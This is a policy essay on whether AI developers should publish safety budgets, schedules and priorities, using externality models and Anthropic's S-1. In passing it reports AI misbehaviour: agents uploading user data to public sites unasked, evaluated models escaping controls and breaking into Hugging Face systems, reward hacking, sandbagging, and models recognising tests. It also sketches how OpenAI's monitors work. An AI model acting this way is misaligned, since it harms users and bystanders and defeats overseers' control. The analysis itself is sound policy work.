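# Should AI developers publish their safety budgets, schedules and priorities?

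## What a safety-investment plan contains and who might read it

AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind train large AI models and sell access to them. In a safety-investment plan, a developer states how much it will spend on making its models less dangerous, when it will finish that work, and which dangers it will address first. Most such plans are private, though some developers now publish parts of them. The people who bear the risks from these models include users and people who never chose to use them.

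Suppose a developer sells an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. The developer's engineers find that about once in a thousand jobs, the agent uploads a customer's file to a public website to finish its work. They plan to fix this in nine months. Whom should the developer tell in the meantime, and what should it disclose? This example is invented, but similar incidents have happened. OpenAI disclosed six safety incidents in September 2026. In two of them, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, models put data or an image on public file-hosting services without asking the user.

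The developer could announce only that the flaw exists. It could also disclose parts of its plan, such as the date of the fix, how many people are working on it, or why other flaws come first.

### Budget, schedule and criteria

Safety work here means research, testing, monitoring, security and staffing meant to reduce harm from an AI system. People disagree about what counts. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) notes that alignment techniques, the methods that make a model behave as its developer intends, both reduce risk and help make the model capable. A developer could therefore classify the same project as safety or as product development.

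A safety budget is the money, staff or computing power set aside for safety work over a stated period. For example, a developer might assign forty engineers and a tenth of its research computing power to safety work next year.

A safety schedule is a list of safety goals with target dates, such as "By 1 March the agent will ask before it uploads any file."

Prioritisation criteria are a developer's stated rules for deciding which risks or flaws to work on first. For example, a developer might say that it fixes flaws that could injure people before flaws that leak data.

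A budget, a schedule or a set of priority criteria tells a reader little without the other two. If the schedule allows nine months to fix a leak, a large team could be working as fast as it can on a hard problem, or two engineers could be starting in month eight. Only the budget would distinguish those cases. The criteria would show whether the developer is putting off the fix to work on a more serious problem or on a new feature. If the developer published only the budget, readers would know what it spends but have no result to check the spending against.

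A developer can also set the order of its safety work without giving dates. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages for a model (research, use by staff, release to outsiders) and requires a safety review, or gate, before the model moves to the next stage. If a model needs more time, OpenAI holds it back.

### Compute

Much of an AI company's safety budget is compute, which is time on specialised data-centre chips, used to train, test and run AI models. Training is the long computation that produces a model, and inference is running the finished model to answer requests or do tasks.

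Compute is usually measured in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour, so a thousand chips running for a day use 24,000 GPU-hours. Chips differ in power, so a raw count can mislead. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log all its workloads in GPU-hours, weight them by type of chip, and publish how the total is divided among uses. In their mock disclosures, a company under no restraint uses 66 per cent of its compute for research to make models more capable. Under a slowdown, that share is 20 per cent, and serving customers takes 51 per cent.

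Compute belongs in a safety budget because safety research competes with a company's other work for the same chips. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that splits a committed stock of compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In this model, more compute for safety means less for capability research or customers. A company that announces a larger share for safety is therefore also announcing, at least implicitly, a smaller share for something else.

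A share of compute means little until the reader knows what it is a share of. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the cost of a new monitoring system at roughly 20 per cent of the inference compute being monitored. OpenAI did not disclose how much of its total compute it monitors, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* pointed out. If monitored inference made up a tenth of the total, the system would cost about 2 per cent of OpenAI's compute; if it made up half, about 10 per cent. (The figure is unrelated to OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 per cent of its compute to alignment research.)

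### Documents that resemble a plan

Developers already publish a good deal about safety, but most of it is not a plan. A system card, the report that accompanies a new model, describes what the model did in tests. If the developer had tested for unwanted uploads, the card might give a rate of one in a thousand, but it would not normally include a date for fixing the problem.

An incident report describes what has already gone wrong. OpenAI began publishing such reports regularly in September 2026, and warned that they describe individual instances and don't show how often models misbehave, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. The deadline for a report is six business days if the case is ready for disclosure and twelve if it needs a minor investigation, with more time for complex cases, according to Asianet Newsable.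 These deadlines are for informing the public, so a developer could meet them and still take nine months, or two years, to fix the problem.

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on severe risks, and it sets out which capabilities require which safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, sorts models into tiers. For instance, a model reaches the middle tier for biological and chemical weapons when it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. The framework covers severe harm, including incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in losses. A leak of single files would probably fall well below that level, even if it mattered a great deal to the people named in them.

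Frameworks already contain some timetables. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a research organisation that tests AI models, lists concrete timelines for when and how often to run evaluations among the features the frameworks share. A safety schedule would add the dates when missing safeguards are expected to be ready, which these timelines don't cover.

### Commitments, goals and forecasts

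"Nine months" is also ambiguous because it could be a commitment, a goal or a forecast. A commitment is a promise, and breaking it counts as a failure. A goal may be revised. A forecast states what its author expects to happen, so a wrong forecast isn't a broken promise. "We will fix the leak by 1 July", "we aim to fix it by 1 July" and "we expect the fix to take nine months" could all describe the same repair, but a hospital deciding whether to give the agent access to its records would want to know which one it had been given.

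In Anthropic's own documents, whether a delay counts as a shortfall depends on whether the deadline was a requirement or a goal. In an October 2024 review of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for severe risks, Anthropic (2026) records several instances in which it fell short of the policy's requirements, including a round of evaluations that it finished three days late. The Frontier Safety Roadmap is Anthropic's public list of safety goals. In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) moved one of its security targets back four and a half months, from 15 May to 30 September, and logged the move as a change of priorities rather than a shortfall.

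Safety plans often include forecasts alongside goals. The roadmap calls it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, AI systems could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers in some fields. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of former roadmap entries, also gives a degree of confidence for individual goals. For example, one entry sets a target date for building an automated method of finding ways around Anthropic's safeguards that would match the outside testers the company pays, and expresses "moderate confidence" in meeting it.

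It is debatable how firm the line between a commitment and a goal is. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the roadmap as a list of non-binding goals and notes that the same revision of the policy dropped an earlier commitment to pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi complains that Anthropic distinguishes "public goals" from "commitments" when the commitments do not bind it either. Any voluntary promise is open to this complaint, since the company that wrote it can rewrite it, but a commitment at least establishes in advance what would count as breaking it.

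Even then, someone has to judge whether a breach has occurred. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk. This has the form of a commitment, but OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable.

### Who might read a plan, and what they could decide

The more a reader can do about a flaw, the more useful it is to know about it, and different readers can do quite different things.

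A regulator who learned of the leak could ask the developer for more detail, request further tests, or recommend changing the rules for everyone. Kolt and colleagues list these among the responses open to governments. The whole plan is relevant to such decisions, because a regulator comparing two companies with the same flaw would want to know why one needs nine months and the other six weeks.

Investors decide whether to put money into a company, and at what price. Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public, gave roughly 80 of the 261 pages in the main body of its prospectus to risk factors, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. Besides a list of what could go wrong, a safety budget and schedule would help investors judge how hard the company is working to prevent it.

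Employees can raise an alarm, ask to join an understaffed project, or resign. They tend to see more than outsiders do. Anthropic shares an unredacted roadmap with all full-time staff and has a channel for them to report suspected breaches of its scaling policy.

Customers, meaning the firms that pay for the agent, could keep sensitive files away from it, add their own check, or buy from someone else. Users are the people who work with the agent, and in many workplaces they had no say in the purchase. They can decide which files to give it. To make that decision, they only need to know what the flaw is and how to avoid it, not how large the developer's safety team is.

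Bystanders have the fewest choices. A patient whose record is in an uploaded file may never have heard of the agent and cannot avoid the risk by not using it. If told of the risk, the patient could ask for the file to be removed, watch for fraud, or complain to a lawmaker. Companies can be bystanders too. In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation escaped their controls and broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Notice of weak containment at OpenAI would have been useful to Hugging Face's security staff, whether or not Hugging Face was an OpenAI customer.

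Kolt and colleagues propose that developers share details of development and deployment only with governments, and information on risks and safeguards with governments, other participating developers and independent experts. Customers, users and bystanders are not among the recipients. The scheme is designed around technical and policy responses, and a scheme with another purpose would need different recipients.

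### What the developers publish

The table sets out which parts of a plan each of five large developers makes public, as of late November 2026.

| Developer | Budget | Schedule | Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No forward budget in its roadmap; an estimate for one past week | Yes: a public list of goals, most with target dates, partly redacted | In part: reasons for individual changes of priority |
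| OpenAI | No overall budget in the documents named here; an estimate of what monitoring costs | No list of dated goals in those documents | Yes, for severe risks |
| Google DeepMind | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Meta | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| xAI | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

"Not checked" means unknown. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may publish any or all of the three parts.

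Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 per cent of its AI research and development compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The figure records use in a single past week and does not commit any compute to future safety work. It is a share of research and development compute, which is only part of the compute the company uses.

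OpenAI promised in August 2026 to revise its Preparedness Framework, its policy for the most serious risks, but gave no date. The posts listed on OpenAI's *Safety* news page between 7 October and 9 November include system-card updates, a community safety report and an account of how the company detects misbehaving models. None of the titles mentions a safety budget or timetable.

OpenAI is more explicit about its criteria. Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a capability counts as risk-relevant only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that areas that could cause severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria go on a separate research list. This list includes sandbagging, a model's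 deliberate underperformance in tests. The company has also explained individual priorities. It prioritizes tests of biological capability over other weapons tests because biological threats could be more severe, and when it moved its research to more secure systems in August 2026, it prioritized safety and alignment work.

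## Why a developer's interests differ from those of the people affected

Suppose the developer of the file-leaking agent could fix the flaw in three months instead of nine by moving engineers off a new product. If it keeps to nine months, it can sell the product sooner. A hospital patient whose record is leaked to a public website in month five gets no benefit from the earlier sales. Economists call such a harm an externality because it falls on someone other than the person or firm that made the decision. One argument for publishing safety-investment plans relies on the claim that externalities lead developers to spend too little on safety work or to fix the wrong flaws first.

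### The externality argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Safety work reduces the harm that a developer's models do.
2. Some of that harm falls on people outside the company.
3. The developer gives harm to outsiders less weight than it gives its own costs.
4. Safety work costs the developer money, compute or time.

If all four are true, the developer will stop spending on safety while another dollar would still prevent more than a dollar of harm. This will happen even if everyone at the company is careful and honest.

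Anthropic has accepted much of this in writing. In October 2026 it filed an S-1, the form the US Securities and Exchange Commission requires before a company sells shares to the public. In the filing, Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", including the many people who have never paid for a model, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports. In an earlier draft, it also acknowledged that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

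Most of the disagreement is about how much weight a developer gives to outsiders' losses. A company would have no externality problem if its leaders cared as much about a stranger's loss as about their own, or if it had to pay for every harm it caused.

If the argument is right, outsiders cannot assume that a developer's schedule is the one they would have chosen, so they have reason to want to see it. The argument does not by itself show that developers should publish their plans, because governments could respond to an externality with taxes, liability or direct rules.

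### A model of private and social spending

A small model shows how large the gap could be. Let H be the expected harm if the developer spends nothing on safety, meaning the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. After the developer spends an amount s, the expected harm falls to

H·e^(−ks)

where k measures how well the spending works. If k is 1 per billion dollars, each extra billion removes about 63 per cent of whatever harm is left, so the first billion does the most good.

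The developer bears only a fraction f of the harm. This fraction covers everything that makes harm count in its decisions, including damages, lost customers and its leaders' concern for other people. The developer therefore chooses s to minimise

s + f·H·e^(−ks)

It keeps spending until one more dollar saves it exactly one dollar, which happens when k·f·H·e^(−ks) = 1. Solving for s gives

s* = ln(k·f·H)/k

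If k·f·H is 1 or less, even the first dollar isn't worth it to the developer, and it spends nothing.

The table uses H = $100 billion and k = 1 per billion dollars. These values are illustrative, not estimates of any real company's position.

| Share of harm the developer bears (f) | Safety spending | Harm that remains | Part that falls on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $4.6bn | $1bn | None |
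| 50% | $3.9bn | $2bn | $1bn |
| 10% | $2.3bn | $10bn | $9bn |
| 1% | Nothing | $100bn | $99bn |

A developer that bears a tenth of the harm spends half as much on safety as one that bears all of it, and ten times as much harm remains. The developer saves $2.3 billion, while other people lose $9 billion. It stops spending when another dollar would still prevent ten dollars of harm, because only one of those ten dollars would fall on the developer.

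The gap grows when safety work is less effective. If k is 0.1, it takes $10 billion to do what $1 billion did before. A developer that bears all the harm then spends $23 billion and leaves $10 billion of harm, while one that bears a tenth of the harm spends nothing and leaves all $100 billion.

The fraction f also differs between flaws, and this affects which ones a developer fixes first. Suppose one flaw will cost paying customers $1 billion, and the developer would lose 80 per cent of that amount, or $800 million, through refunds and cancelled contracts. Another will cost bystanders $10 billion, and the developer would lose 5 per cent of that, or $500 million. If the repairs cost the same, the developer has a financial reason to start with the flaw that harms customers, although the other does ten times the damage.

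The model leaves out some points in the developer's favour. Some safety work improves the product, so its true cost is lower than the amount spent. AI also benefits people who don't pay for it, and a developer that ignores those benefits could move too slowly as well as too carelessly. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes a result in which faster development slightly lowers existential risk, because safety can arrive sooner.

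### When a company cannot pay for the harm it does

Even if courts made a developer liable for every harm, it could pay only until its assets ran out. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this "judgement-proof problem" in 1986. A party that cannot pay in full has too little reason to take care. It also has too little reason to buy insurance, since much of the premium would cover losses that it could otherwise leave to the victims.

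Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of an accident that does $1 trillion of damage, so the expected harm is $100 billion. A company with $100 billion in assets can lose at most $100 billion, which makes its expected loss $10 billion. It therefore bears a tenth of the expected harm, as in the third row of the table, even though the law holds it fully liable. The company also gains nothing financially from making the accident smaller unless the damage falls below $100 billion, because a $1 trillion accident and a $5 trillion accident would both bankrupt it.

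Anthropic could pay for a lot of harm. On 30 September 2026 it held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, a figure the economist Charles Jones uses in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). At that rate, Anthropic's cash and investments would cover about 13,000 deaths. Its owners could also lose the value of their shares, which was around $1.5 trillion when the company went public in November, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). At the same rate, that is equivalent to about 150,000 deaths. An engineered pandemic could kill far more people. Leaked medical files would cost far less, so the judgement-proof problem hardly weakens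 the incentive of a company this rich to repair the file-leaking agent.

Insurance could help if insurers charged careful developers less. But insurers often lack reliable data on large AI losses, according to Econofact, and Anthropic warns in its S-1 that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers also appear ready to exclude some or all uses of AI from ordinary business policies. According to Semafor, OpenAI had raised $60 billion from investors and had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, although accounts of the amount differ. Some AI companies have considered "self-insuring" by setting aside investors' money for claims. This would make cash more likely to be available when a claim arrives, but it wouldn't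 raise the limit on what the company can pay.

### Competition over release dates

A delay for safety costs a developer sales. In the draft prospectus, Anthropic told investors that new models drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $185 million a day. If holding back a model for thirty days cost it a tenth of that revenue, the delay would cost about $550 million. (The tenth is a guess for the sake of the example.)

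If a delay lost the developer $550 million, the public would usually lose much less, because most of the customers who left would buy a similar model from a rival and still get their work done. Much of the developer's loss would be a transfer to other companies. Developers therefore have a reason to release earlier than affected people would want, even if everyone agrees about the danger.

Competition also reduces the benefit of delaying a release. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model on the original date, the developer that waited loses sales and protects almost nobody. Anthropic warns in the S-1 that other companies may not adopt similar safety measures, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that Anthropic will not slow down by itself. He also reads the filing as a claim that the company will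 lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, which means using AI to build better AI.

Developers sometimes accept delays. Anthropic disclosed in its S-1 that it had put off training a powerful model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. OpenAI cancelled the release of its latest model in September 2026, also over security. Competition did not determine either decision. But both companies faced risks serious enough to stop a whole model, and they would not necessarily hold one back for a flaw that leaks individual files.

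### Different time horizons

Companies discount the future, counting a dollar next year as worth less than a dollar today. At a discount rate of 15 per cent a year, a company would treat $1 billion of harm ten years away as a loss of about $250 million. Economists who study society as a whole often use much lower rates, and at 3 per cent the same harm counts as about $740 million. The company would give the harm about a third of the weight that an economist using the lower rate would, even if it expected to pay for all of it.

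Large bills also push a company to seek revenue soon. By its November filing, Anthropic had signed purchase and lease contracts worth about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About $70 billion of this falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, roughly twice the company's revenue in the first nine months of that year. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* points out that the company must pay many of these bills whether or not it uses the capacity. Delaying a release would therefore be harder to argue for when sales are slow.

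Long contracts can also give a developer a reason to avoid disasters. A company that has committed to ten years of payments needs to stay in business for ten years, and a disaster in year four would ruin it.

### What the developer knows and others do not

A developer knows more than a hospital that buys its AI agent about how often the agent leaks files. Buyers who can't tell a safe agent from an unsafe one won't pay extra for the safe one, so a developer that spends more on safety gets no extra sales. Patients are even worse off, because someone who finds their medical record on a public website may never learn that an AI agent put it there, let alone whose agent it was, and they can't sue if they can't trace the harm.

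In the model, this kind of ignorance lowers f. Publication could raise f, because hospitals could compare suppliers and victims would know where to look. It would do less about the other reasons the interests differ, since it wouldn't give a company more money to pay damages or remove the pressure of rivals' release dates.

Developers also have an incomplete understanding of their own models. In the draft prospectus, Anthropic said that a model may recognise when it is being tested, which it called a "significant limitation" on its ability to assess its models. Some capabilities may also go unnoticed until after release. A published plan would include the developer's mistakes about its models, and readers who treated the dates and priorities as settled would repeat those mistakes.

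### Jones's estimate of what society should spend

Jones asks how much society as a whole should be willing to pay to reduce existential risk from AI. He considers the danger that a person could use AI to kill on a vast scale, for instance with an engineered virus, and the danger that an AI system far more capable than people could wipe them out, perhaps without malice (Gilson, 2026).

In the simplest version of his estimate, he assumes a life is worth $10 million. Avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is then worth 1 per cent of that, or $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per person in the United States. If the danger is spread over twenty years, society could justify paying $5,000 per person each year, or about 5 per cent of GDP.

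Jones notes that the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, through reduced economic activity, to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least as large.

The simple calculation assumes the money would remove the whole risk. Jones's full model allows for spending that works only in part, and compares the consumption people give up with the lives the spending is expected to save. In most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is justified, even if future generations count for nothing. According to *Preventing the terminator scenario*, on the investor's blog klementoninvesting, the best amount in Jones's model is 5.9 per cent of GDP a year if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk instead of half, rising to 29.5 per cent if the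 welfare of future generations counts too.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. It considers a planner who wants the best outcome for everyone and cannot stop AI development. Even if the risk is near the bottom of the range that AI experts give, the planner would pay at least 10 per cent of consumption each year to avoid catastrophe. But this estimate assumes that the payment guarantees a good outcome, which no actual safety programme can do. The baseline also assumes that AI would raise economic growth to 30 per cent a year, which makes survival unusually valuable.

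Both estimates depend heavily on the probability of disaster, which comes from expert opinion. If that probability were one in a million, Jones's simple calculation would give $10 per person instead of $100,000.

Jones's result also doesn't establish what a particular company ought to spend. One per cent of US GDP is roughly $300 billion a year, while Anthropic's operating expenses for everything it did in the first nine months of 2026 came to $34.5 billion. Governments, universities and other companies would have to supply most of a sum that large. The result does support one part of the externality argument, that the harm to outsiders could be very large compared with anything a developer would lose.

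### Anthropic's S-1

A company about to sell shares has to tell investors how it makes decisions and what could go wrong, so Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, is a good place to look for conflicts between shareholders' interests and everyone else's. Anthropic amended the filing several times, and the shares began trading on 19 November.

#### The duty to balance

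Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Its directors must balance the financial interests of stockholders, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public purpose in its charter. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

The patient with the leaked file is plausibly one of the people materially affected, so the directors are allowed to spend shareholders' money to protect that patient. In the model's terms, the duty allows them to act as if f were higher, but it doesn't specify how much higher. A board could decide that preventing a dollar of harm to a bystander is worth giving up a dollar of profit, or only ten cents.

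CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* explains that enforcement is also weak. The company must report on its progress at least once every two years, but the law requires no independent audit. Shareholders can sue the board for neglecting the public benefit if, alone or together, they hold 2 per cent of the stock or stock worth $2 million. At the offering price of $83, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 18 November, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares. A patient who owned no stock could not bring this kind of suit, but might still be able to bring an ordinary claim for damages.

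Anthropic also warned investors that its board may not resolve conflicts in favour of shareholders. It told them that the law protects directors from liability if they make informed, disinterested decisions that consider all three interests. That protection would also cover directors who considered the patient's interests and then decided to release the agent anyway.

OpenAI's charter is stricter. On safety and security issues, the board must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' interests, though it still decides what that mission requires.

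#### Risks to whom

The risk factors in Anthropic's public filing fill 93 of its 335 pages, up from roughly 80 pages in the draft. SpaceX, which went public in June, used 38 of more than 250 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This is unusually full disclosure of danger, but Anthropic wrote it for people who might buy shares. For example, Anthropic warns that its models could develop too fast for adequate safeguards, which could lead to safety incidents, new regulation and damage to its reputation, and so hurt the business.

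A risk factor is meant to tell investors how a company could be harmed, so Anthropic can hardly be blamed for describing only its own share of the harm. But while investors need to know what a catastrophe would do to the share price, people living near the catastrophe would want to know how likely it is and when the safeguards will be ready.

#### Compute costs and safety spending

Anthropic gives detailed figures for compute. It spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, more than half of its operating expenses. The third quarter accounted for $9.9 billion of this, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. About $5 billion went on short-term capacity, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts.

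Anthropic also says its customers consistently want more compute than it has. Safety research therefore also costs the company the sales it could have made with the same chips. In the third quarter, Anthropic earned about $1.70 in revenue for each dollar of compute and infrastructure, even though some of that compute went to research that earned nothing directly.

The September draft gave no figure for spending on safety research, according to The Indian Express, and press accounts of the public filing don't report one either. The nearest amount they mention is a $200 million commitment to work with governments on studying economic and social changes, reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Whether this counts as safety work depends on the definition. The full filing may still include a safety figure, especially since Anthropic added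 text on AI safety in its amendment of 2 November, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

### What can bring the interests together

There are good reasons to think f is well above zero, at least for some harms. They protect customers better than they protect bystanders.

**Customer demand.** Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that safety and commercial success go together because businesses want models that they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Customers have power over Anthropic because its five largest provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many customers can leave whenever they like. A hospital would object to an agent that uploads its files, and because it has duties to its patients, its demands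 would protect them too. But customers' demands protect bystanders only when the customers have a reason to care about them, and a hospital loses no money when someone else uses the same model to attack a stranger's computer.

After a public disaster, a developer would lose customers, staff and political goodwill, whoever the victims were. Concern for its reputation therefore gives it a reason to protect bystanders, provided that people would hear about the harm and could trace it to the developer. Small leaks spread over thousands of strangers might never make the news. Anthropic warns that a serious incident at any leading developer could bring a backlash against the whole industry. Each company thus has a reason to want the others to be careful, but the others also bear part of the damage when it is careless.

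In the draft prospectus, Anthropic said that the returns on its safety investments were currently unclear. If safety reliably paid for itself by attracting customers and improving the company's reputation, Anthropic would probably have told investors so.

**Liability.** Courts can make a developer pay people who never bought anything from it. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors in a copyright case, and they did not need to be Claude customers to have a claim. Liability is the only force described here that gives victims money. It works best when victims can prove who harmed them and the developer can afford to pay, which is much more likely with copied books than with a pandemic.

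**The motives of founders and staff.** Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they were concerned that it was not on a path to develop AI safely. In principle, this motive covers more people than any other, since concern for humanity includes bystanders. But outsiders have trouble measuring it, and it exists alongside ordinary financial motives. The founders sold more than 23 million shares in the offering, worth almost $2 billion at the offering price, and they still have an interest in the company's growth. A sincere founder may also believe that the world is safer if a careful company leads the race, so concern for the public becomes a reason to move quickly.

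**Control of the company.** Anthropic says in *The Long Term Benefit Trust* that its legal form lets directors weigh the public interest, but that it did not consider this enough, so it created a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. The Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. The founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the ordinary vote, so outside investors cannot force the company to cut its safety budget to increase profit.

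They cannot force it to spend more on safety either. According to thezvi, the founders and employees together can also overrule the Trust, and he doubts that the Trust functions as an AI safety body. A bystander's protection therefore depends on the judgement of a few people. The trustees are supposed to consider the long-term benefit of humanity, but the patient with the leaked file cannot vote for or remove them.

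## Safety budgets and what counts in them

To publish a safety budget, a developer has to choose a unit, decide which work counts, and pick a total to compare the result with. Each choice can change the resulting percentage severalfold, and a reader who sees only the percentage can't tell which choices the developer made.

In an invented example, the developer of the file-leaking agent spends $10 billion a year, with $8 billion going on compute and $2 billion on its 4,000 staff. The same $10 billion can also be divided into $6 billion for research and development and $4 billion for serving customers. Only 160 people work full-time on safety research and on tests for dangerous capabilities. They cost $80 million and use $120 million of compute.

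### Money, staff and compute

That team makes up 4 per cent of the developer's staff and accounts for 2 per cent of its spending and 1.5 per cent of its compute. All three figures are accurate, but a company that wanted to look careful would publish the staff figure because it is the highest.

Measuring safety effort in money lets a developer combine salaries, chips and outside testers in one sum, but that sum also reflects prices. If the developer had to rent chips at twice the usual rate, its spending on safety compute would double and its researchers would get no more done.

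Headcount is probably the easiest figure for employees to check, since they know who works on what. But it doesn't show whether the researchers have enough compute, and 160 people without it can run few experiments on large models. It's also unclear how to count people who split their time, since an engineer who spends Fridays on safety could count as one person, a fifth of a person or nobody.

Compute figures leave out staff time, so they exclude work such as reading transcripts or interviewing testers. The share of compute spent on safety also depends on how fast the company is growing. If a company's compute doubles every six months, a safety team with a fixed number of chips has its share halved in that time.

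Companies may not keep the records needed for a compute budget. Gan notes that Anthropic manages its compute as one pool and assesses it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Anthropic's estimate of a 6 per cent safety share relied on best-effort labels.

### The borderline items

Most disagreements about the size of a safety budget concern work that has more than one purpose.

Some safety work also makes the product better. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for success at practice tasks, which engineers call environments. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped all changes to its environments for about a month to repair them, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of them for problems such as broken tasks and reward hacks, which let a model earn the reward without doing the task.

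To see what such flaws can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 hackable environments. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other companies' systems, while none of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. On this evidence, repairing environments is safety work. But a broken task also wastes compute, and the model learns nothing useful from it, so a developer with no interest in safety would fix many of them too. A strict count might include only the repairs that the developer would have skipped if nobody outside the company could be harmed, but an auditor could not easily identify them.

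Security also protects both the company's property and the people a thief might attack with a stolen model. As part of its security work in 2026, Anthropic cut the number of accounts with standing access to models or customer data, which any software company might do. It also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, which makes it harder for a misbehaving model to reach other people's computers.

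Content moderation, the blocking of abusive or illegal material, clearly reduces harm, and a parent would probably count it as safety spending. A reader worried about engineered viruses might leave it out, because moderation mostly deals with familiar harms that the law already requires companies to address.

Monitoring deployed models is a running cost. If the number of customers doubles, the developer has to monitor twice as many jobs, and its safety spending rises even if it learns nothing new about making models safe.

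Capability tests can serve both the safety team and the sales team. A test of whether a model can break into computers helps the safety team spot a danger, and a high score may also help sell the model to security firms. Tests of general coding skill mostly guide product development, though they sometimes reveal a dangerous skill.

### One developer's accounts under two definitions

The table applies a narrow and a broad definition to the invented developer. The narrow one includes only work whose sole purpose is to reduce harm to outsiders.

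| Item | Yearly cost | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research with no product use | $150m | Counts | Counts |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | $50m | Counts | Counts |
| Training the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests | $400m | Left out | Counts |
| Security | $300m | Left out | Counts |
| General capability tests | $200m | Left out | Counts |
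| Monitoring of deployed models | $250m | Left out | Counts |
| Content moderation | $150m | Left out | Counts |
| **Total** | | **$200m** | **$1.5bn** |

The developer spends 2 per cent of its $10 billion on safety under the narrow definition and 15 per cent under the broad one.

The choice of which total to divide by further widens the range of possible percentages. If the developer divides the broad figure by its $6 billion of research and development spending, it can report 25 per cent. That would be misleading, because the broad figure includes monitoring and moderation, which are costs of serving customers, not research. Without them, the figure is $1.1 billion, or about 18 per cent of research and development spending. The narrow figure is 3.3 per cent of the same total.

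So the same company could publish any figure from 2 to 25 per cent for the same work. Even without adopting the whole broad definition, it could triple its reported safety share of total spending, from 2 to 6 per cent, by reclassifying only the instruction training.

### OpenAI's monitoring and Anthropic's engineers

In August 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic published figures that readers could easily mistake for safety budgets.

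OpenAI's figure was the cost of its new monitoring system, about 20 per cent of the cost of the inference it monitors. Detectors that use little compute first inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the fragment of text it produces at each step. They pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators, which use more compute. OpenAI expects staff who receive a top-priority alert to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

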